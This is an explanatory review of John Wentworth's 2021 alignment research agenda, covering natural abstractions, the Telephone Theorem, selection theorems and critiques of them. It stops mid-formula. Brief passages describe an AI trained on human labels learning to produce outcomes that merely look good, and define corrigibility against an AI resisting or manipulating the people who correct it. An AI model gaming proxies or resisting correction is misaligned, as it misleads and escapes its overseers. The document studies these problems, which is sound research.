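# John Wentworth's 2021 research agenda on abstraction and agency

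## What Wentworth set out to do in 2021, and why

John Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make capable AI systems pursue what people actually want. During 2021 he published a research programme in instalments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites that carry much of the field's theoretical work. He believed that nobody yet had a proper mathematical account of what an agent is, or of what it means for an agent to have goals and a picture of the world, and that aligning a powerful AI would probably fail without one. He therefore proposed to work out that account first by studying bacteria, markets and neural networks, beginning with abstraction. By his definition, an abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps whatever matters for predicting distant things and drops the rest. For example, a gas can be summarised by its energy,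 volume and particle count, leaving out the position of each molecule.

The main posts of 2021, in order, are:

- 6 April: *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Intro*
- 15 April: *Computing Natural Abstractions: Linear Approximation*
- 31 August: *The Telephone Theorem*, on which information survives over long distances
- 20 September: *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*
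- 28 September: *Selection Theorems: A Program For Understanding Agents*
- 30 September: *Some Existing Selection Theorems*
- 1 October: *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*
- 10 December: *The Plan*

The LessWrong post "Research agenda update" (6 August 2021) is by Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, and is not part of Wentworth's agenda.

### Bacteria and markets

In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan (AXRP episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*), Wentworth traced his questions to two puzzles. One comes from biology. An E. coli bacterium swims towards sugar, but at its scale each reading of the sugar concentration is very noisy, so it has to follow the trend. Sensor molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups when they meet sugar and lose them at a steady rate. An adaptation mechanism returns the number of phosphate groups to baseline if the concentration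 stays high but stops rising. While the concentration rises, the number stays up and the cell keeps swimming. When the concentration falls, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction.

Biologists describe this as a creature gathering information, keeping a model of its surroundings and making decisions. But their working models are equations for the chemistry, which contain no goals or beliefs. Wentworth wanted a way to recover the goals and beliefs from the equations.

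The other puzzle is that even an ideal financial market need not have a utility function, though the coherence theorems suggest it should. These theorems, a family of results about rational choice, imply that a trading system should behave as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function if nobody can extract free money from it. Extracting free money from a market is extremely hard, so Wentworth looked for the market's utility function. He found that economists had already established that one need not exist, a result known as the non-existence of a representative agent.

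A market can lack a utility function over its holdings because its preferences depend on its history. Suppose the traders in a market jointly hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares, and later hold 150 of each. If the trades along the way enriched people who like Apple, the market's prices will now favour Apple, and likewise for Google. The exchange rate the market accepts therefore differs between the two cases even though the holdings are the same, which no utility function over holdings allows. The coherence theorems implicitly assume that this kind of path dependence does not occur.

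Filan objected that a very powerful AI will presumably resemble an ideal agent more than it resembles E. coli, and asked why Wentworth didn't study ideal agents directly. Wentworth agreed that he wants to understand the ideal case, but said a mathematician needs some information about what the ideal looks like before writing it down, and that information comes from real agents. If a real system doesn't fit the theory of ideal agency, that strongly suggests the theory is wrong. The market example supports him well because it exposed a hidden assumption, though by his account studying the bacterium had so far only raised a question.

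### The Plan

Wentworth set out his full strategy in December 2021. The first step is to resolve the confusions about agency, and the second is "ambitious value learning", building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. He chose the ambitious target because it is the best outcome available. He knew of only one strategy that might be easier and had no probably fatal flaw, which was to simulate people working on alignment for a very long time. He did not expect machine learning to imitate people accurately enough for this before AI became dangerous.

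Wentworth illustrated this confusion with sample questions. Is an E. coli an agent, and if so, what are its world model and goals? Does a given trained neural network contain smaller agents, and what are their goals? Given two agents with completely different pictures of the world, how could anyone tell whether one is trying to help the other? He complained that people can make up answers to all of these, but the answers do not carry over to new kinds of system. He contrasted this with launching a satellite, where engineers know the subproblems and the safe approximations, and can trust that both will hold for the next mission.

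This is also why he did not think that alignment researchers could simply build, measure and improve. That method needs a way to measure whether a change is a step towards the goal. Researchers can invent proxy measures of alignment, he wrote, but improving a system against them would be like extending the range of gliders in the hope of reaching the moon. He still wanted engineering as a way to gain understanding, just as failed attempts to build amplifiers had led physicists to their first decent understanding of semiconductors. He aimed to build a "thermometer" for abstractions, a tool that would take in a simulated environment or a trained network and return its abstractions in a standard form.

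Wentworth started with abstraction because many of the other questions depend on it. Determining whether a network contains an agent requires a principled way to pick out part of the network. Specifying human values in physical terms requires accounting for the fact that, as Wentworth noted in the *Project Intro*, humans care about trees, cars and other people, and not directly about quantum states. His natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture about why this might be manageable: the physical world allows low-dimensional summaries, human concepts match them, and many kinds of mind converge on them. If so, an AI would end up with approximately our concepts, and we could specify those concepts exactly.

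The next step was to prove selection theorems, which are theorems about what kind of agent a selection process, such as evolution, training or a market, will favour. Wentworth expected them to accomplish most of what remained of the agenda. An early target was modularity, the tendency of organisms and trained networks to divide into semi-separate parts. An argument for why modularity arises would include the conditions under which it holds, so a researcher could check whether a new system meets them. Wentworth expected a curve fitted to the modularity scores of many trained networks to work only until somebody built a system unlike those networks.

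The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, had been working on the theory of agents for much longer than Wentworth. He expected to move faster because, in his view, MIRI had mostly asked how to build an AI with certain desirable properties, such as goals that stay stable when the AI modifies itself, and had treated agency in general as secondary. His example was MIRI's work on "tiling" agents, which create copies or successors of themselves. This looked to Wentworth like a baseline model of evolution, since researchers could add small mutations to the copies and compare the result with how organisms evolve. But MIRI had set the problem up as proof systems proving things about successor proof systems, which nobody would do if they wanted to study evolution.

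Scott Garrabrant, who led the later period of that work at MIRI, disagreed in the comments. He said that MIRI had always aimed to understand agency in general, and that its work resembled AI design largely because of how its ideas turned into papers. He therefore thought MIRI's lack of progress should lower Wentworth's estimate of his own chances at least as much as if MIRI had pursued Wentworth's programme for half as long. Garrabrant didn't think the estimate should fall very much, since MIRI had averaged only about four public-facing researchers on the work over the decade, and he endorsed Wentworth's programme. Their real disagreement was about reflection, an agent's reasoning about itself. Garrabrant thought it might be central to agency, while Wentworth expected it to become far easier once the rest was in place.

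The forecasts in *The Plan* were unusually definite:

| Subject | Wentworth's forecast in December 2021 |
|---|---|
| The plan working in time | Better than a 50/50 chance |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Median of maybe 10 to 15 years |
| A workable paradigm for agency and alignment | About 5 years |
| Efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions | Demo-ready in the first half of 2022 |

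Wentworth used "paradigm" to mean a general roadmap and a set of tools, in a field where researchers did not yet know which questions to ask. He based the five-year estimate on "eyeballing the current rate of progress" and a gut feeling, and he called his median estimate for the arrival of AGI a gut estimate too. His better-than-even odds also depended on other people's work, including MIRI's. The timing of AGI hardly affected his choice of work, because he would change strategy only when AGI was 18 to 24 months away. He allowed that time for assembling something from whatever he understood by then.

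### True Names

*The Plan* mostly asserted, rather than argued, that proxy measures of alignment are bad enough to make iteration useless. Wentworth (2022) supplied the argument a few months later in *Why Agent Foundations?*, along with a standard for the definitions he was looking for. The most obvious way to align an AI is to have people label outcomes as good or bad and train the AI to pursue the good ones. People will sometimes label bad outcomes as good, so the AI learns to produce whatever looks good. It may also learn a goal that matches the labels in training but departs from them elsewhere. These faults need not be serious while the AI stays close to its training conditions, but they become serious when it optimises hard.

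The principle at work is Goodhart's law, under which a proxy for some value stops being a good proxy when it becomes the target of optimisation. Wentworth illustrated it with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it produced, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They then switched to rewarding total weight, and the factory made lumps of steel.

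Many people conclude that every measure is an imperfect proxy and that Goodhart's law always wins. Wentworth thought this basically wrong. For some concepts there is a mathematical definition that still captures the concept when something optimises hard against the definition, and he called such a definition the concept's True Name. (He originally described it as "sufficiently precise", and changed the word to "robust" after a reader pointed out that precision was beside the point.)

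His example is secure equipment that gives off radio signals. The designers want an eavesdropper to learn nothing from these signals about the ones inside the equipment. Even if the radio signals and the internal signals have zero correlation, an eavesdropper can look for other relationships between them, because correlation picks up only straight-line ones.

A radio can leak information about an internal signal even when the correlation between the leak and the signal is zero. Suppose the signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the radio leaks Y = X². X and XY, which equals X³, both average 0. The covariance of X and Y, which is the average of XY minus the product of their averages, is therefore 0, and so is their correlation. Yet anyone who sees Y knows whether X is 0.

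Mutual information counts the dependence that correlation misses. It is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about the other:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Before seeing Y, the eavesdropper's uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Afterwards it is 0 bits in one third of cases and 1 bit in the other two thirds, an average of about 0.67 bits. The difference, about 0.92 bits, is the mutual information, so the equipment leaks more than half the signal even though it passes the correlation test.

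The mutual information between X and Y is zero exactly when they are independent, meaning p(x,y) = p(x)p(y) for every pair of values. An eavesdropper who sees only Y then can't learn anything about X, because anything computed from Y alone is also independent of X. Zero correlation doesn't guarantee this secrecy, because uncorrelated variables can still be dependent in ways an eavesdropper can exploit.

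The whole agenda uses the conditional version of this idea. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of the two gives you no more information about the other. Suppose someone picks either a two-headed or a two-tailed coin, with equal chance, and tosses it twice. The tosses always match, so they share 1 bit of mutual information, but they share none once you know which coin it was. In Wentworth's definition of abstraction, the internal details of far-apart systems are likewise independent of one another given the right summaries. For instance, an engineer who knows a resistor's resistance can ignore its molecules when working out what happens in a distant part of the circuit.

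### The objection that zero is out of reach

A commenter under the post objected that real mutual information is never exactly zero, and that nobody could confirm it if it were. If two fair, independent coins both land heads, heads, tails in three tosses, the mutual information calculated from that sample is about 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero.

Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose that a proxy V is within e of the true utility U everywhere. Let a be the option with the highest true utility, and let b be the option that the proxy ranks highest. Then

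U(b) ≥ V(b) − e ≥ V(a) − e ≥ U(a) − 2e.

The outer steps use the closeness of the proxy, and the middle step holds because b has the highest proxy score. So maximising the proxy loses at most 2e, however hard anyone optimises. On a scale of 0 to 100, if the proxy is never off by more than 1 point, maximising it loses at most 2 points. The nail factory went so wrong that its proxy must have been far off somewhere. Counting nails works tolerably when the nails are ordinary, but the incentive led the factory to make nails that weren't.

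This resolves the complaint about exact zero, though small leaks can still add up. For example, 0.001 bits per signal can become 1,000 bits over a million independent signals. It does much less to resolve the complaint about confirmation, because the bound requires the proxy to be close everywhere, including in places nobody has tested, and no finite set of measurements can establish that. The commenter argued that nobody can work out mutual information from finite samples, even approximately. Wentworth replied that engineers can design for a property they couldn't check in an arbitrary system, just as programmers avoid infinite loops even though no general method can detect them all. The commenter objected that the comparison fails because we only ever see physical systems from outside. Wentworth's answer still seems right for equipment whose designers understand how it works, but it is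 harder to apply to a trained neural network, because the original problem is that we don't understand how the network works.

### Whether human values have a True Name

Mutual information is an easy example because mathematicians had already defined it. Some concepts people care about may not have such a definition, and Wentworth added "insofar as such a thing exists" when he discussed human values. He listed substitutes, one of which is a "pointer", a procedure that would generate the definition without anyone having to write it, much as competition and reputation produce decent nails without a formula for a good nail. Another is a True Name for a narrower target such as corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's readiness to accept correction without resisting or manipulating the people giving it.

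The narrower targets may be no easier. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, guesses that corrigibility, empowerment and manipulation have no True Name, or at least none useful for alignment. He thinks people feel manipulated when they trace an action to someone else's free will instead of their own, and that they picture free will as having no causes. But desires have causes, and even true facts can change what a person wants. The better an AI can model a person, the less it can make sense of the difference between advising and manipulating them.

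The first commenter on Byrnes's post argued that such a definition may exist after all. A general intelligence probably solves problems by splitting them into subproblems. If the part working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the whole would stop functioning, so any working general intelligence must already contain some form of non-manipulation between its parts. The commenter admitted that this gives no hint of what the definition would be. Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts. Even if the argument holds, it concerns parts of a single mind that serve the same overall goal. Extending it to an AI and a human, whose goals may differ, would take a further argument.

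A commenter under *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's latest yearly update, questions whether the natural abstraction hypothesis extends to human values. The commenter accepts that natural abstractions exist but doubts that love and humour are among those an AI would learn, because such concepts may depend on how human minds in particular work. On that view, humans and machines could share a True Name for "tree" but not for "love", and ambitious value learning would need True Names for both.

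## Abstraction: the six-month project and its theorems

Wentworth had been publishing work on abstraction since at least 2020. In April 2021 he announced a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and a plan to spend at least six months on it. In the project's introduction, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he split the hypothesis into three claims and proposed an experiment for each. (The dimension of a summary is the number of separate quantities in it.)

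| Claim | Meaning | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a summary of much lower dimension than the system holds all the information relevant far away | Simulate something realistic in low-level detail and check whether the information that reaches distant parts is low-dimensional |
| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language | Run the same kind of simulation and check whether people recognise the summaries |
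| Convergence | Many kinds of mind learn and use roughly the same summaries | Train a predictor or agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions and look for them inside it |

Wentworth's case for abstractability came largely from ordinary science. Billions of things could conceivably affect how fast a sled slides down a hill, including the phase of the moon, yet an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. He thought convergence was a more mathematical question that should be settled, as far as possible, with theorems about which systems learn which abstractions in which environments. At that point he wasn't sure what those theorems should be.

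One commenter argued that human-compatibility must be false, because science would be easy if people already thought in the world's natural summaries. Wentworth left himself open to this objection by describing the summaries as "exactly" the concepts people typically use. In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of the work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) adopt a weaker reading that avoids it, in which human concepts are natural abstractions but people have not learned every natural abstraction.

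Wentworth planned to use the experiments and the theorems to improve each other until he had his abstraction thermometer. As a final test, he would apply it to the real world and check whether it returned objects that people recognise. Another commenter worried that a tool built from human mathematics would be biased towards human-looking answers. Wentworth replied that information at a distance is a property of the universe, much like the conservation of energy, so aliens' predictions would have to be consistent with it even if their physics looked very different.

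### Why the experiments stalled

The first two experiments require a way to compute which information about one part of a simulation reaches another part far away. The direct method is to average over every possible value of all the noise in between. In general this problem is #P-complete. Solving a #P-complete problem means counting all the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any solution exists, the task in an NP-complete problem.

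Even writing down the answer can be impossible. In Wentworth's example of a chair, the answer would be a table of the probability of every combination of states for the patches of wood in one part, given the states of the patches in another. With 100 patches and 10 possible states for each, the table would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

Wentworth already had a working proof of concept for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. He hoped to extend it to more complicated systems by treating them as approximately linear within small regions, but this plan failed because of chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until almost any long-range prediction fails. Wentworth expected natural abstractions to consist of the information that survives chaos, so he needed a method that could identify it. But a chaotic system repeatedly returns close to its earlier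 states along a path that lies mostly outside any small region, where the linear approximation no longer holds.

A rule that doubles a number at each step shows the difficulty. On an endless line, 0.3 and 0.8 become 0.6 and 1.6, and you can recover the starting numbers by halving. If the line is wrapped into a circle of circumference 1, only the part after the decimal point counts, so both numbers land on 0.6 and you can no longer tell where you started. Doubling is chaotic on the circle but not on the line, even though the two rules are identical within any small region.

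Some useful systems are not chaotic, and a commenter suggested looking for easier cases between the two extremes. Wentworth instead returned to what he called "glacially slow theorizing" and looked for ways to generalise statistical mechanics, which physicists already use to summarise chaotic systems such as gases.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth was most excited by the result in *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. He treats the physical world as a network of variables that interact directly only with their neighbours. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes everything inside it independent of everything outside. For example, the contents of a closed box can affect the outside only through the box's walls, or through the contents' state when someone closes or opens it.

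Now take a series of nested blankets, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, such as successive layers of air around a toaster. Anything that M₀ reveals about the outer layers has to pass through each layer in turn. The argument then runs as follows:

1. **Information about M₀ never rises from one layer to the next.** Once you know Mₙ, the next layer can't tell you anything more about M₀. It follows that I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀;Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0. The term after the equals sign is what Mₙ could still tell you about M₀ if you already knew Mₙ₊₁, which is exactly the information lost in that step.
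2. **The information converges.** Mutual information can't fall below zero. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach a limit, provided it was finite to begin with.
3. **The losses shrink to nothing.** Near the limit, each step loses almost no information. If a step loses none at all, both layers support the same conclusions about M₀, so P(M₀|Mₙ) = P(M₀|Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.
4. **What survives is equal across layers.** Write fₙ(Mₙ) for the probabilities P(M₀|Mₙ). In the limit, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁), and this shared quantity carries all the remaining information about M₀. Wentworth called such an equality a deterministic constraint.

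For example, let M₀ be two random bits. At each step, one bit is copied exactly and the other is flipped with probability 0.1. The copied bit always contributes 1 bit of information. After n steps, the noisy bit differs from its original value with probability p = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, so it contributes 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit is wrong | Information from the noisy bit | Total information about M₀ |
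|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.53 bits | 1.53 bits |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.08 bits | 1.08 bits |
| 20 | 0.494 | 0.0001 bits | 1.0001 bits |

Only the clean bit is left in the long run. A sealed box of gas behaves similarly if the layers are snapshots of its molecules at successive times. Collisions scramble the molecules' positions and velocities, as the flips scramble the noisy bit, but the energy, number of molecules and volume are the same in every snapshot. Long-term predictions therefore depend on those three quantities. Physicists already used conserved quantities this way for change over time, and Wentworth's theorem extends the idea to distance in any direction.

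A predictable change doesn't count as a loss. The air some distance from a toaster is cooler than the toaster, but if you know by how much, you can correct for the difference.

The equality also only needs to hold in the limit. Suppose you cut two copies of a piece of string, each with an independent error of about 1 mm, throw the original away, and then repeat this with each copy. After 100 rounds, a single string will typically be off by about 10 mm. But the average of all the strings after n rounds has a typical error of only √(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) mm, which never exceeds 1 mm. The average changes less and less from one round to the next, so it preserves information about the original length even though every copy is noisy. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that holds only in the limit is an average of roughly this kind, but he had no proof.

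Wentworth had found the conservation condition two and a half months before the theorem but abandoned it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. He returned to it when he noticed that the information passing through nested blankets has to level off. The condition appealed to him partly because finding quantities that stay equal across layers means solving equations, which is often hard but much easier than averaging over all the noise. The functions fₙ should also typically take far less space to store than the full table of probabilities for the chair.

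### Exponential families and the conjectured general form

During those two and a half months Wentworth worked mainly on a different result, published as *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*. It concerns the form a probability distribution takes when a good summary of the data exists.

Suppose you want to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from 1,000 measurements. You can throw the measurements away once you have their sum and the sum of their squares, because those two numbers hold everything relevant to the estimate. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. The original Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem concerns independent measurements X₁, X₂, … from a single distribution with unknown parameters Θ. A sufficient statistic whose size stays fixed as the measurements pile up exists exactly when the distribution has the exponential-family form:

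P[X|Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ)ᵀ Σᵢ g(Xᵢ) ) · Πᵢ h(Xᵢ)

Here Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The data and the parameters interact only inside the exponential, through the sum of the g(Xᵢ), and that sum is the summary. For the normal distribution, g(x) = (x, x²).

The natural abstraction hypothesis also involves variables that become independent given a small summary, so Wentworth guessed that abstractions would follow the exponential form too. Because the parts of a physical system are not independent measurements, he extended the theorem to sparse networks, in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary of dimension D exists, nearly all the variables must fit the exponential form. When each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, fewer than k²D variables can be exceptions. In a circuit of simple logic gates with k = 6, a ten-number summary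 allows fewer than 360 exceptions, even if the circuit has a million gates.

A commenter pointed out that "dimension" needs some care here, because a sufficiently strange function can pack any list of numbers into a single number. So the theorem has to exclude such functions. Chan and colleagues later wrote out the full proof, but still had some of these technical conditions to clarify.

By September, Wentworth had combined the two theorems into a conjecture about what all abstractions look like. He gave it in the update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*:

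P[X_L, X_H] = (1/Z) · exp( g(X_H)ᵀ Σᵢ fᵢ(X_L) ) · P[X_L | (X_H)₀] · P[X_H]

X_L stands for the low-level details, X_H for the abstraction, and (X_H)₀ for a fixed reference value of X_H. Each fᵢ depends only on a small local part of X_L. At the reference value, distant parts of X_L share no information, so the exponential accounts for all long-range dependence. Wentworth allowed for a limited number of exceptions.

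In a simple gas, X_H could be the temperature T and fᵢ the energy of molecule i. With g(T) = 1/(k_B T₀) − 1/(k_B T), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T₀ a reference temperature, the formula gives the distribution of molecular states that physicists already use.

Wentworth had rough arguments for the conjecture under extra assumptions, but no general proof. He still felt "very close" to the project's first big milestone, a working version of the thermometer for simulated systems. In December he forecast demo-ready algorithms.

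In 2022 Wentworth thought he had a proof connecting the generalised theorem to abstraction, but he later told Chan and colleagues that the proof was wrong. He put an 80% chance on the statement itself being wrong.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who published his own review of Wentworth's work in March 2023, had found another gap. The generalised theorem assumes that a short summary of the observations exists. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, a small set of quantities links distant parts of the world, but this does not guarantee such a summary, because estimating even one of those quantities can require all the data. The centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, for example, but no short summary of the measurements keeps everything relevant to estimating it. Soares thought that assuming the summary came close to assuming the conclusion.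 Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

### What the Telephone Theorem leaves open

A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found its mathematics "pretty tautological". By definition, P(M₀|Mₙ) contains all the information in Mₙ about M₀, and it has to settle eventually because information can't keep disappearing forever. The commenter suspected that Wentworth really wanted quantities such as temperature or volume, and had no idea how to find those in a general system.

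This seems right about the proof. We can pick out the clean bit in the example above only because we know how the example was built. Still, the theorem gives researchers something definite to search for, and such searches have succeeded many times in physics.

In the appendix to their review, Chan and colleagues warn that the word "deterministic" can also be misleading. In the two-bit example, someone who sees layer 20 would be about 50.6% confident in the original value of the noisy bit, and someone who sees layer 21 would be about 50.5% confident. So fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) get closer as n grows, but they aren't exactly equal at any finite layer.

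The reviewers' most serious objection concerns abstractability. Wentworth had written that this claim was "now basically proven", though he noted that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. The reviewers replied that low dimension is the whole point of the claim, and that the theorem does not limit how much information survives. If both bits were copied exactly, the theorem would still hold, but the "summary" would be as large as the original. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat "deterministic" as practically implying "low-dimensional", which he now thought was arguably false in general. The case for abstractability therefore still rests on examples like the sled.

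The theorem also describes only what happens in the infinite limit, while most useful concepts apply at moderate distances. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about that speed long before it can reach another galaxy. Soares made a similar complaint about a later result, which required infinitely many variables and so couldn't explain a concept like "window" in a world with finitely many windows. Wentworth accepted the criticism and later said that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

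He also accepted that his results ignored how a mind represents information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though their input and output share all their information. Two minds could therefore hold the same abstractions, by Wentworth's measure, without either being able to translate the other's. This matters for alignment because he wanted to find human concepts inside an AI. Wentworth said this problem had been his main work for the past month.

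Wentworth disagreed with the reviewers about the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Their positions share 1 bit of information, since seeing one particle tells you which side the other is on. But if you describe them by their centre of mass and the distance between them, those two variables may share none. Wentworth answered that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours variables that each describe one small patch of space. That rules out arbitrary mixtures of distant patches, but physicists often use the centre of mass too, and he had no theorem showing when such a description is acceptable.

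Soares's broader complaint was that Wentworth read too much into his technical results. His clearest example was Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, partly because a market will pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose a deal costs Alice $1 and gives Bob $3, and then a second deal does the reverse. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second, although accepting both would leave each of them $2 better off. Soares replied that sufficiently capable traders would take both deals and settle up between themselves, or sign a contract in advance to share the gains. He reported that Wentworth changed his mind on this point during their conversation.

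The experiments remained the weakest part of the project. Chan and colleagues were worried that almost two years after the announcement, no one had run a major test of the hypothesis, which Wentworth called mainly empirical. He had run some experiments without writing them up. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, but this "basically did not work". A calculation of "local" abstractions in an image-generating network worked quite well, by his account.

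Wentworth replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right definitions, and that without those definitions it was hard to know whether he was measuring the right thing. That is a fair reason to delay a decisive test, but it doesn't explain leaving the Game of Life result unpublished. A write-up of the failure could have helped other researchers see which part of the theory needed repair.

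## Selection theorems: which kinds of agent selection favours

The theorems on abstraction describe the world that agents have to model. To study the agents themselves, Wentworth turned to selection theorems, which identify the kinds of agent that selection favours in a broad class of environments. A selection theorem can do this without mentioning selection, by showing that every other kind of agent does worse and so would be selected against.

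Wentworth used the "kind" of agent to mean its type signature, a programming term for what a function takes in and returns. *Selection Theorems* divides the question of an agent's type signature into three and uses the coherence theorems to show what answers look like.

| Question | What it asks | The coherence theorems' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | What are the agent's parts, mathematically? | A utility function and a probability distribution |
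| Interfaces | What passes between the parts, and between the agent and the world? | Observations update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and the agent takes the bets with the highest expected utility |
| Embedding | How do the parts relate to the physical system? | Only through behaviour: the system bets as if it had these parts |

Charlie Steiner, a commenter, expected researchers to pick whichever representation suited their purpose, such as one that lets them compare two models' ratings of the same future. Wentworth replied that the system may not fit the chosen representation. If a model assigns equal probability to a patient recovering in 2 days or in 30, an interface that reports only the average will return 16 days, an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability.

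### What the coherence theorems assume

Suppose an agent pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It loses 20 cents whatever the weather. To avoid such sure losses, its prices for the two tickets must add up to $1, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1. Coherence theorems extend this reasoning to conclude that an agent maximises expected utility unless another strategy dominates its own, doing at least as well in every case and better in some.

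Wentworth thought hidden assumptions were the main reason these theorems fail for real agents, especially humans. One is that the agent has no internal state that affects its preferences. The market for Apple and Google shares breaks this assumption because its prices depend on which traders are rich. In *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, Wentworth conjectured that once the theorems allow for internal state, the undominated strategies are those of a committee of expected-utility maximisers, or "subagents". He had proved this only for a version without probabilities.

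The theorems also define utilities only over outcomes that the agent can bet on. People care about whether a friend is happy, for example, but no bookmaker could settle a bet on that, because nobody observes the answer directly. Economists and AI researchers nevertheless use the theorems to justify utility functions over whole states of the world. Without some such restriction, even a rock maximises a utility function that rewards lying still. Wentworth wanted to know in what sense an E. coli approximates an expected-utility maximiser and a rock doesn't.

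The theorems usually need a resource like money to measure losses. Wentworth hoped that power might sometimes serve instead, because Alex Turner had proved that, under certain assumptions about the environment, the best plans for most goals involve gaining power.

*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that no theorem shows an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. Suppose an agent prefers a trip to Rome to the same trip minus $1, but has no preference between either of these and a trip to Oslo. No utility function fits these preferences, because Oslo would need the same utility as both versions of Rome. The agent could swap Rome for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome minus $1, and lose a dollar. But it can avoid this loss by remembering that it once held Rome and refusing anything worse.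 Theorems that rule out this agent assume that it can rank every pair of options. Because the agent's rule depends on memory, the example also strengthens Wentworth's complaint about internal state.

### The Kelly criterion

Wentworth valued the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, because it is directly about selection. It applies to someone who makes a long series of independent bets and can stake any amount up to their whole wealth each time. Bettors who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at each step achieve the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1.

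Take a bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. If a bettor stakes a fraction f of their wealth every time, the average growth of log wealth per bet is

g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope, 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), is zero at f = 0.2, so the best stake is 20%.

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Final wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses | Expected wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
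| 20% of wealth | +0.020 | 7.5 times the start | 51 times the start |
| 50% of wealth | −0.034 | 0.03 times the start | about 13,800 times the start |

The bolder bettor has far more expected wealth, but nearly all of it comes from a few extremely lucky runs. In a typical run they lose almost everything, so after enough bets the cautious bettor will almost certainly have more money. The theorem only predicts which kind of bettor ends up with the money, and doesn't give anyone a reason to want log wealth. A market made up entirely of Kelly bettors behaves like a single expected-utility maximiser, unlike markets in general.

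### The theorems Wentworth hoped for

In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth gave his guesses about the type signature of real agents. He started from Garrabrant's formula (A → B) → A, where A stands for actions and B for outcomes. A → B is a model that predicts the outcome of each action, and the agent takes in this model and returns an action. A chess program, for instance, takes in a way of predicting the position after each move and returns a move. Its choice depends on a model of the future, so future events don't have to affect the present.

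Physics has no built-in models or choices, so Wentworth wanted to prove that some chunks of the world can be described in those terms when summarised from far away. He also expected evolved agents to have goals about natural abstractions, such as trees and people, and to consist of several subagents, possibly each with its own world model, rather than having a single utility function. He was most interested in agents' internal structure, particularly whether selection produces separate modules for the world model, the goals and the search for good actions. If researchers knew that it did, they would have a better idea of what to look for inside a trained network.

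Most existing selection theorems describe the best possible agent. Wentworth expected more from studying optima that are broad or robust. An optimum is broad if small changes to the system's parameters reduce performance only slightly. Evolution and the gradual adjustments used to train neural networks are unlikely to find an excellent design if every similar design is terrible. An optimum is robust if a small but lasting change in the environment has little effect on performance. Selection works from a limited sample of situations, so it should favour designs that don't depend on the details of that sample.

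Robustness may also favour agents that search for solutions themselves. A robot that always faces the same maze can follow a fixed route, but if the maze changes every day, the robot does better to work out the route on arrival. Wentworth took the general argument from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* and thought turning it into a theorem was a very promising project.

### Do broad peaks favour modules?

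A system is modular if its parts interact through interfaces much simpler than the parts themselves. Organisms are highly modular. For example, biologists can swap a bacterium's receptors to make it follow a different chemical, or turn a fly's antennae into legs by manipulating specific genes. Wentworth offered several arguments that broad optima should be modular, one of which used the matrix of second derivatives at a peak.

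For two parameters, call the sizes of the diagonal entries a and b, and the interaction between the parameters c. The determinant is ab − c², so interaction makes it smaller. Wentworth concluded that peaks are broadest when interactions are small. But for a quadratic peak, the set of points within a height ε of the top is an ellipse with area

2πε / √(ab − c²).

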